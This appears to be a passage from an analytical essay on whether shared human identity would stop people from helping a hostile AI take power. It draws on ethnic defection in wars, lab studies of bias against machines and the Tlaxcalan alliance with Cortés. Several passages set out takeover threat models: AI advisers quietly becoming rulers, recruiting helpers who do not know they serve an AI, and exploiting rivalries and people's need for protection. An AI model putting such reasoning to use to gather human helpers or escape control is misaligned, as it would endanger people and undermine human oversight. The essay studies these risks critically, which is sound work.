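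De Melo and Terada conclude that people treat machines as outsiders by default, but readily stop doing so when they have a better clue to who is on their side. Their evidence is weaker for culture than for emotion. They analysed same-culture and different-culture pairs separately, so they did not directly test whether the gap between cooperation with humans and with machines was smaller in one than in the other. They also found that, when faces showed no emotion, participants tended to cooperate more with foreign humans than with humans of their own culture, perhaps to avoid seeming prejudiced. That would widen the gap between foreign-looking humans and machines even if people had nothing against machines.

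### Whether robots bring humans together

The common in-group identity model makes the stronger prediction that merely thinking about robots will make people feel closer to other humans. Jackson and colleagues tested this in six studies with more than 3,000 participants.

The first study found that people who were more anxious about robots tended to be less prejudiced against other human groups. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then ran experiments. In one, people who read an article about robots taking over human jobs were slightly more tolerant than people who read that robots were a fad.

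In another experiment, participants rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or a person of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, their boss or their child's spouse. Those who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles scored the human groups almost 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who did not. In an imaginary community where bonuses averaged about $100, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white ones when everyone was human, but only $1.29 less when some workers were robots. Across all the studies, thinking about robots reduced prejudice by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect.

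The last two studies also measured how strongly people identified with other humans. In both, reminders of robots strengthened this identification, and people who identified more strongly were less prejudiced. In one study, however, the reminder had no overall effect on prejudice.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. Participants may have found an immigrant more acceptable as a son-in-law only because the next candidate on the list was a robot. In the final study's prompt about robots, the researchers asked participants to "consider how you might feel about other humans" as robots became more common, which more or less told them what result the researchers hoped to find.

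Evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way. In data from 37 countries, Jackson and colleagues found that prejudice had increased more in those that automated fastest, partly because of unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes how automation has increased competition for jobs in the United States and strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots may unite people who see them as a distinct group, but divide people who see automation only as an economic change. None of the six studies measured whether people would refuse to help a machine against other humans, which is different from feeling closer to those humans.

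### What later studies found

Later studies mostly find that people treat machines worse than humans, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), Zhou, Corbett and colleagues pooled 146 studies from 2003 to 2024, each comparing how people responded to a human partner and to an artificial one that performed equally well.

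People were clearly less generous to machines than to humans. The gap in prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money, was 0.65 standard deviations, so the average person with a machine partner was less generous than about three quarters of people with a human partner. People also behaved less morally towards machines, or felt less guilty about how they treated them, with a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. Each estimate rests on fewer than ten studies, but their results were consistent.

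For trust, however, the gap was only 0.02, effectively zero, in 18 studies of whether people would rely on a partner or take a risk on one. The gap was also small and not statistically significant in economic games where each player had to anticipate the other's choices. People seem to see less reason to be kind to a machine, but they rely on it and bargain with it much as they would with a person.

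Trust probably matters more than kindness to whether people would work with an AI system. A collaborator needs to believe that the other side will keep its promises, but does not have to care about its welfare. In the Afghan survey of Pashtun and Tajik villagers, ethnicity also seemed to matter mainly because people trusted officials from their own group.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". They review a 2019 experiment that separated the effect of what a partner was from the effect of what people believed it to be. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when people learned that their partners were bots. The bots' behaviour had not changed, so this knowledge must have reduced cooperation. The penalty therefore cannot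 protect anyone who does not know that their partner is a machine.

Yasseri and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. Of these experiments, it comes closest to testing a norm that people enforce. A community could presumably do the opposite and punish members who cooperated with machines.

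Experiments have had mixed results on whether labelling a partner as human or machine affects cooperation. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with language-model agents labelled as a human, a rule-based program or a language model, and the label affected how often people cooperated. In the group experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people responded to how the group behaved, and labels did not predict whether they cooperated. The two results may be compatible, because group members were anonymous and saw only combined results, so they could not single out a machine for worse treatment, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has only one other player.

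Researchers have also begun to test the models themselves for group bias. In an example from *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), a model divided points equally between two members of the same group, but favoured its own group when choosing between a member and an outsider. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models went along with a majority 13.3 percent of the time when they had no information about who was in it, and 17.4 percent of the time when it was made up of fellow AI systems, in contrast with humans. These experiments test the behaviour of models, so they are not evidence about people's loyalty.

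### Favouritism and betrayal

None of the human participants had to betray anyone. A player in de Melo and Terada's experiment could win at most $30, and the worst a student in Fraune's could do was make a stranger listen to an unpleasant noise. A Chechen who joined the Kadyrovtsy might have to kill a neighbour, and might endanger his own relatives if he later changed his mind. Low-stakes games measure favouritism in how people share out small benefits and harms, rather than willingness to betray.

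It is hard to predict how higher stakes would change people's choices. Someone who keeps a few dollars from a robot might still work with one that could protect their family, and a student who spares a robot some noise might never let a human come to serious harm for its sake. Fraune mentions soldiers who bonded with their bomb-disposal robots and hesitated to send them into danger, which suggests that attachment to machines can affect decisions outside the laboratory. But their hesitation does not show that they would risk a comrade instead.

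Opinion surveys would have a similar problem. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI systems deserve legal rights, or who feels deeply attached to a chatbot, might still refuse to help an AI harm people, while someone who feels nothing for machines might help for money.

The games also left out other people's disapproval. Fraune's students chose the volumes in private, and de Melo and Terada kept their players anonymous even to the experimenters. A Kurdish village guard, by contrast, carried his rifle in front of neighbours who might call him a donkey or tell the PKK where he lived.

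## Whether shared humanity would stop people from helping an AI

Some researchers fear that a future AI system could try to take power from people against their will. Such a system might need human helpers, at least at first. If people refused to help it simply because they are human, the shared-humanity boundary would be a real protection. The history of ethnic defection suggests an argument that it would not be:

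1. Ethnic boundaries did not stop people from fighting for the other side.
2. The people who crossed wanted protection, a reward or revenge, had rivals in their own group, or acted under threat, and an organisation was looking for recruits like them. None of this depends on which boundary a person crosses.
3. People do not feel shared humanity more strongly than they feel ethnicity, and nobody enforces it more strictly.
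4. Shared humanity would therefore not stop people from helping a hostile AI any better than ethnicity stopped them from helping the other side in a war.

A hostile AI here means a system that works against the interests of people in general, whether or not its helpers know it.

The conclusion is only a comparison between ethnic boundaries and the boundary between humans and an AI. It could be true even if hardly anyone helped the AI, because hardly anyone defected in the ethnic wars either. It also doesn't establish whether the helpers would make any difference.

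The premise about ethnic boundaries holds if it means only that some people defected. Ethnicity may still have deterred many others, as the Afghan survey suggests for Tajiks. If shared humanity deterred people equally well, it might stop a great many of them, but not all, from helping an AI.

### Which causes would carry over

People act on fear, greed and grudges outside ethnic wars too. A man who hates his neighbour would hate him just as much if the ally available to him were an AI.

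But these motives led to defection only because recruits had strong protectors and, usually, a leader they already knew. An AI system with no territory or human allies could not protect anyone this way, so people would have little to gain by siding with it. The same causes could plausibly apply, though, to a system that already has power or human partners.

Rivalry between humans is probably the motive for defection that would most easily extend to helping an AI. In the ethnic wars, people often sided with an outsider because someone in their own group seemed more dangerous. Many Americans already see other people as a greater danger than AI itself. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet Brian O'Neill, a computer science dean at the university, said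 that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". This worry gives people a reason to distrust AI, but also to want a powerful one on their own side.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay published by AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested imagining "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" instead of a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers.

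In that scenario, most of the helpers would not know they were helping an AI. An official who carries out a minister's orders seldom asks who advised the minister. In laboratory experiments, people's bias against machines disappeared when they did not know their partner was a machine, so shared humanity would presumably not restrain these helpers.

### The Tlaxcalans and Cortés

Kokotajlo's best-known example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. In 1521 he attacked its capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by the estimates Kokotajlo gives, between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. About 99% of his soldiers were local.

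The most important of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederation of perhaps 300,000 people surrounded by Aztec territory. The Spaniards came from a continent the Tlaxcalans had never heard of, spoke an unknown language, and brought horses, steel and guns. If the presence of a very foreign outsider were enough to make local enemies set aside their quarrels, one would expect the Tlaxcalans and Aztecs to have done so.

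The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards hard at first. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in Cortés's army, they mistook the Spaniards, who were travelling with Totonac people from the coast, for vassals of the Aztecs. Even this early hostility, then, apparently had more to do with the Aztecs than with the Spaniards. After several battles, the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards made an alliance.

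The Tlaxcalans faced the choice again in the summer of 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. Spanish chronicles report that the new Aztec ruler sent envoys to Tlaxcala with gifts and proposed an alliance against the foreigners. The two peoples spoke the same language and worshipped many of the same gods. A Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept, but the other leaders refused. Cortés had him hanged the following year for leaving the campaign. The chroniclers may well have embellished the debate, but Tlaxcala certainly sheltered the beaten Spaniards and then marched with them on Tenochtitlan.

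Kokotajlo's essay describes Tlaxcala as a city considering rebellion against the Aztecs, but it was independent. It had resisted Aztec attempts to absorb it for decades and had been Cortés's ally since the previous autumn. The difference matters here because the Tlaxcalans were continuing an old war alongside a new ally, not betraying a state they belonged to.

Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a small force never has to be stronger than all its opponents combined. Kokotajlo acknowledged in the essay that he is not a historian. He later read three history books on the conquest and concluded that his original claims were correct.

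Some readers objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases did more than diplomacy to defeat the Aztecs. This is a serious objection to his account of why the Spaniards won, but disease does little to explain why the Tlaxcalans joined them, because smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, months after the alliance began.

Another objection is that the natives did not share an identity at the time. A commenter on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that they were separate and often hostile peoples, not "an undifferentiated mass". They were loyal to their own city-states and looked for allies against one another, especially against whoever was strongest. "Indian" was a category Europeans brought with them, so the Tlaxcalans had no indigenous cause to defect from and do not meet Kalyvas's definition. Accounts of the conquest written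 in Nahuatl decades later do use a phrase meaning "we people here" to distinguish the locals from the Spaniards, but this shared identity seems to have grown out of the conquest and so could not have prevented it.

Tlaxcala is therefore good evidence that a strange and dangerous newcomer does not quickly create a common identity among people who lack one. It is much weaker evidence about an identity people already have, and nearly everyone alive today knows they are human. The Spaniards were also far less foreign than an AI would be. Tlaxcalan lords gave their daughters to Spanish captains, so both sides had family reasons to keep the alliance.

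Foreign invaders sometimes unite local rivals. In 1896 the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II defeated an Italian army at Adwa with the help of regional lords, including one who had recently competed with him for the throne and negotiated with the Italians. But Menelik was strong enough to reward the lords who joined him and punish those who did not. The Aztecs had just fought a war in their own capital, and their envoys could do little more than ask for help.

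### How strongly people feel the boundary

Most people seem to favour humans in principle. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control, a level of support few political causes have. But respondents risk nothing by agreeing with a principle, and those polled had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Someone can want humans to control AI and still distrust the particular people who would do so, just as many Gazans opposed Hamas without wanting Israel to disarm it.

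The experiments with games and robots do not settle the question either, because their stakes were far too small to show what anyone would do in a war.

Daily life also reinforces ethnic identity in ways that it doesn't reinforce a shared human identity. A Tamil or a Kurd grows up with a language, songs, and stories about what another group did to their grandparents. No one's grandparents suffered under a non-human enemy, and most people rarely have a reason to think of themselves as human. A conflict with an AI could change this, since people often identify more strongly with a group when it is attacked. But it could just as easily deepen divisions between countries or parties that blamed each other for the disaster.

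### Who would enforce it

Ethnic defectors had to fear rebels, relatives and neighbours from their own group. No organisation polices people on behalf of humanity.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation "gives humanity a unified point of view". He treats this as one reason why AI will eventually succeed humans. His other reasons are that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will go on to build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. People can doubt these predictions and still accept that humanity is politically divided. For example, a government might well thank someone for helping an AI against a rival country.

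States have occasionally agreed to treat someone as everyone's enemy. Lawyers long described pirates as enemies of all mankind, and any state could try a pirate it caught at sea. This suggests that governments could act together against an enemy of humanity if they chose to. But the same governments licensed private ships to rob their rivals in wartime, making an exception for raiders who were useful to them.

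Governments already punish much of what someone might do to help an AI, such as breaking into computers or sabotaging a power station. These laws protect property, companies and states, but do not require loyalty to humans. A helper who broke no law would face only the disapproval of people who found out. In-group policing works when neighbours know what someone has done and agree it is wrong. People may agree that nobody should help a machine kill humans, but they will agree much less about whether it is wrong to follow an AI's advice, defend its rights or decline to switch it off.

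Weak enforcement does have one advantage, because a boundary that nobody defends violently does not drive people to defect the way the PKK's and the LTTE's killings did.

Someone who helped an AI against people would also have fewer places to find protection. A Chechen who joined the Kadyrovtsy was a traitor to some of his neighbours, but he was protected by a state whose courts, police and public approved of him. Every court and police force consists of humans, and if they all cooperated, the AI's helper could be far more isolated than any ethnic defector. But governments mostly compete with one another, so they might not cooperate.

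In November 2026 the British and Chinese governments appealed to the boundary between humans and AI in similar terms. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would ask that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers report incidents quickly, and that independent experts check their work. China's account of that month's talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

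These appeals matter because a norm needs people to agree on what counts as an offence, and rival governments have now publicly endorsed the same principle. But Burnham's proposals are addressed to governments and developers. They would make it easier to notice an AI escaping control, but they do not cover what should happen to an individual who helped it. The principle of human control is also easy to satisfy formally, because an official who approved every recommendation an AI made would still count as a human in control.

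### People who reject the boundary on principle

The ethnic defectors almost always claimed to be loyal to their own people, and none of them argued that their people ought to make way for a superior group. Some people do argue that humanity ought to make way for AI.

Journalists and critics call the view AI successionism. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which defines successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct.

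Sutton is its most distinguished advocate, though his version is milder than that definition. "I do think succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable," he told Patel, and he encouraged people to think positively about it. He said that people can choose whether to consider AIs part of humanity. They could call them "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements, or they could say "they're not us" and be horrified. If he is right, someone who chooses to consider AIs part of humanity would not think that helping one crossed any boundary.

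According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people should not resist the rise of AI. Sutton's *The future of AI* (February 2026) describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, to be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

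None of this makes him likely to help a hostile AI. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which rules out a violent takeover. But someone who shared his views could refuse both to join an AI's attack on humans and to help humans restrain the AI. If the AI were dangerous, that neutrality would help it. There is a rough parallel in ethnic wars, where villagers who informed on nobody usually helped whichever side was hiding among them.

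Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humans. A single sentence on social media is weak evidence of what Musk would do, however.

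These views are rare. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that called indifference to human replacement "a niche position in the AI world" but said it had influential believers. The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, heard people there say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) judged that the position was neither popular nor common and that most people in AI want humanity to survive.

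Torres thinks the label makes the problem look smaller than it is. Many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still hope that a new kind of being will replace biological humans, as long as it is an extension of themselves, such as a copy of their minds in a computer. Torres opposes these people too, though they might not accept this description of their views. Still, the boundary of humanity could be unclear in the way ethnic boundaries have been. Iraqi officials could decide whether to register a Yazidi as an Arab or a Kurd, and people who disagree about whether a copied mind is human will disagree about who has betrayed humanity.

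Successionism might spread further. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain its appeal in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who build AI while believing it could be catastrophic find that hard to reconcile with wanting to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacing humanity would be heroic, or at least inevitable, removes the discomfort. Kulveit expects this pressure to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI. He also notes that successionists can borrow the language of civil rights by calling the defence of humans bigotry.

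This would explain why the belief spreads, but it wouldn't show that the belief is false, since people also adopt true beliefs for comfort. One of Kulveit's separate arguments against it is that "most humans want their children to inherit the future", so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. If most parents feel this way, successionism has little chance of becoming a mass movement. Its believers may still have influence over AI out of proportion to their number.

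### Whether a helper could claim to serve humanity

A larger group wants humans to survive but would let an AI govern them. Teslo calls this handoverism and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their values, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 5 December 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate seems to be one writer's impression, not a survey result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had rejected the idea the week before. The wider public appears to dislike it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research polled about 2,000 Americans on the futures that Silicon Valley considers utopian, and that they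 did not find those futures desirable.

Someone who holds Alexander's view would not knowingly help a hostile AI, because Alexander makes his offer only to an AI that people have found to be benevolent. But people could be wrong about that, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough to be given control. Someone who mistook a hostile AI for a benevolent one could help it while sincerely believing that he was doing it for humanity.

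This is the human version of what Aliyev calls ethnic responsibility, and people could easily reason this way because they disagree about what loyalty to humanity would require. Some may think it means keeping humans in charge, while others may look at wars, famines and nuclear weapons and conclude that it means putting someone more competent in charge. An AI developer whom Teslo met did not like the idea of permanent rule by an AI, but called it "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Akhmat Kadyrov made a similar case for surrendering to Russia.

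Sincerity is only a partial defence. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in, and a helper who claimed to serve people while ignoring what eight in ten say they want would have to explain why he knew better. Many ethnic defectors had the same problem, but later Chechens or Kurds could sometimes undo what a defector had done, as the Iraqi Kurds did in 1991. People might never recover control from an AI much more capable than they were.

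Someone helping an AI that was openly killing people everywhere would find it much harder to claim to serve humanity. Perhaps only a committed successionist could do so. Almost anyone else making that claim would have to believe the AI would leave people alive and reasonably well off.

### Survival and broken promises

That belief points to the best reason to think the human boundary would be stronger than an ethnic one. Ethnic defectors joined other humans and generally expected their families and their people to survive. A Chechen in the Kadyrovtsy could marry, raise children in Chechnya and speak Chechen to them. However much he harmed his neighbours, he had no reason to think he was helping to end the Chechen people.

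Iraq weakens this point, because the Kurdish tribal battalions kept serving Saddam Hussein's government after its mass killing of Kurds in 1988. Their members seem to have expected to be spared. People can apparently work for a government that is destroying much of their own group if they believe that they and their families are safe.

An AI might find it harder than a human government to persuade collaborators that it would spare them. Human governments usually continue to need their collaborators. Russia still relies on Ramzan Kadyrov to govern Chechnya, more than twenty years after his father changed sides, so it has a reason to keep paying him. Collaborators can also look at how a government treated its previous allies. Militiamen working with Israel in Gaza, for example, can look at what happened to its allies in Lebanon. An AI that had just taken power would have no such record, and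 if it became strong enough to manage without people, nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A side that expects to become much stronger cannot easily make a believable promise, because both sides know it will be free to change its mind later.

The Tlaxcalans faced a mild version of this problem. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their local allies and took control of the whole region. Tlaxcala did better than most of these allies. The Spanish king granted it the title of city in 1535, and in the middle of the century its council commissioned a painted cloth almost five metres high, with 87 scenes of the conquest, to remind the crown of what it owed the Tlaxcalans. The crown had some reason to honour that debt because the Spaniards still needed Tlaxcalan soldiers. A party that needed no one's help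 would have less reason to do so.

People sometimes help a side whose promises they doubt because the alternative seems worse. Karuna's surviving followers had little reason to trust the army, but they were more afraid of the LTTE. Someone whose government had lied to him and imprisoned his brother might find an AI's promises at least as believable as the government's.

If an AI would probably kill all humans once it no longer needed them, even a selfish person should refuse to help it. No ethnic defector had such a strong reason to refuse. But this would deter only people who believe that the AI threatens everyone and that their own refusal could make a difference. Someone who expected the AI to win regardless might see no point in refusing, and might change sides as quickly as the Syrian Democratic Forces' Arab fighters did.

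Fear of a common disaster also has little to do with loyalty. Passengers on a sinking boat help to bail it out whether or not they care for one another, but one who believes he has the only lifejacket may stop. This fear could therefore be very effective at keeping people from helping an AI as long as they all believed in the disaster, but it could fail quickly among those who stopped believing.

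### Who would refuse

The ethnic wars suggest that most people would refuse out of caution, as most men in the Afghan survey apparently did. People with a job, a safe home and no deadly enemy would have little reason to risk their job or safety to help an AI.

Others would refuse to help an AI against other people because their family, congregation or colleagues could disown them, as Gazan clans disowned militiamen. This could happen even if no state outlawed such help.

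Some people would refuse on principle to help an AI, even at great risk to themselves, like the non-Jews who rescued Jews during the Holocaust. Xicotencatl may have refused to help the Spaniards for a less generous reason. If the chronicles are right, he thought they would become a greater danger than the Aztecs and was prepared to make peace with an old enemy to stop them.

People already in mortal danger from other humans would find it hardest to refuse an AI that offered them protection. Chechen men during the Russian sweeps and the eastern Tamils whom the LTTE was hunting were in a similar position. Where governments protect people reasonably well, fewer would need to look for protection elsewhere. Shared humanity would probably be more likely to stop people from helping an AI in such places, though much of the difference would be due to good government.

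### What one in 3,000 would mean

If Gaza's Israeli-backed militias had 700 fighters in autumn 2025, which is within the range of estimates, there was one militiaman for every 3,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.1 million people. The same share of the world's 8.2 billion people would be about 2.7 million. This calculation illustrates the scale and is not a forecast.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With 3,000 militiamen, which is closer to the higher estimates, the result would be almost 12 million. There is also no reason to expect the world to resemble Gaza during a devastating war, and many of the 8.2 billion people are small children.

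If shared humanity deterred people a thousand times more effectively than the stigma and fear of collaboration did in Gaza, the same calculation would still leave about 2,700 helpers. The world's population is so large that even an extremely strong boundary can fail to deter everyone. Whether people feel shared humanity more or less strongly than ethnicity affects how many would help an AI, but probably not whether anyone would.

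An AI could have many helpers and still fail. The Gaza militias were too weak to defeat Hamas, and many of Iraq's Kurdish recruits only guarded warehouses. Several million people scattered across nearly 200 countries, most with no special skill or position, might achieve little before others noticed and stopped them.

An AI with only a few human helpers would not necessarily fail, as the damage that a few traitors did to the French resistance shows. Counting helpers doesn't measure how much harm each one can do, which depends on what he controls and who is watching him.
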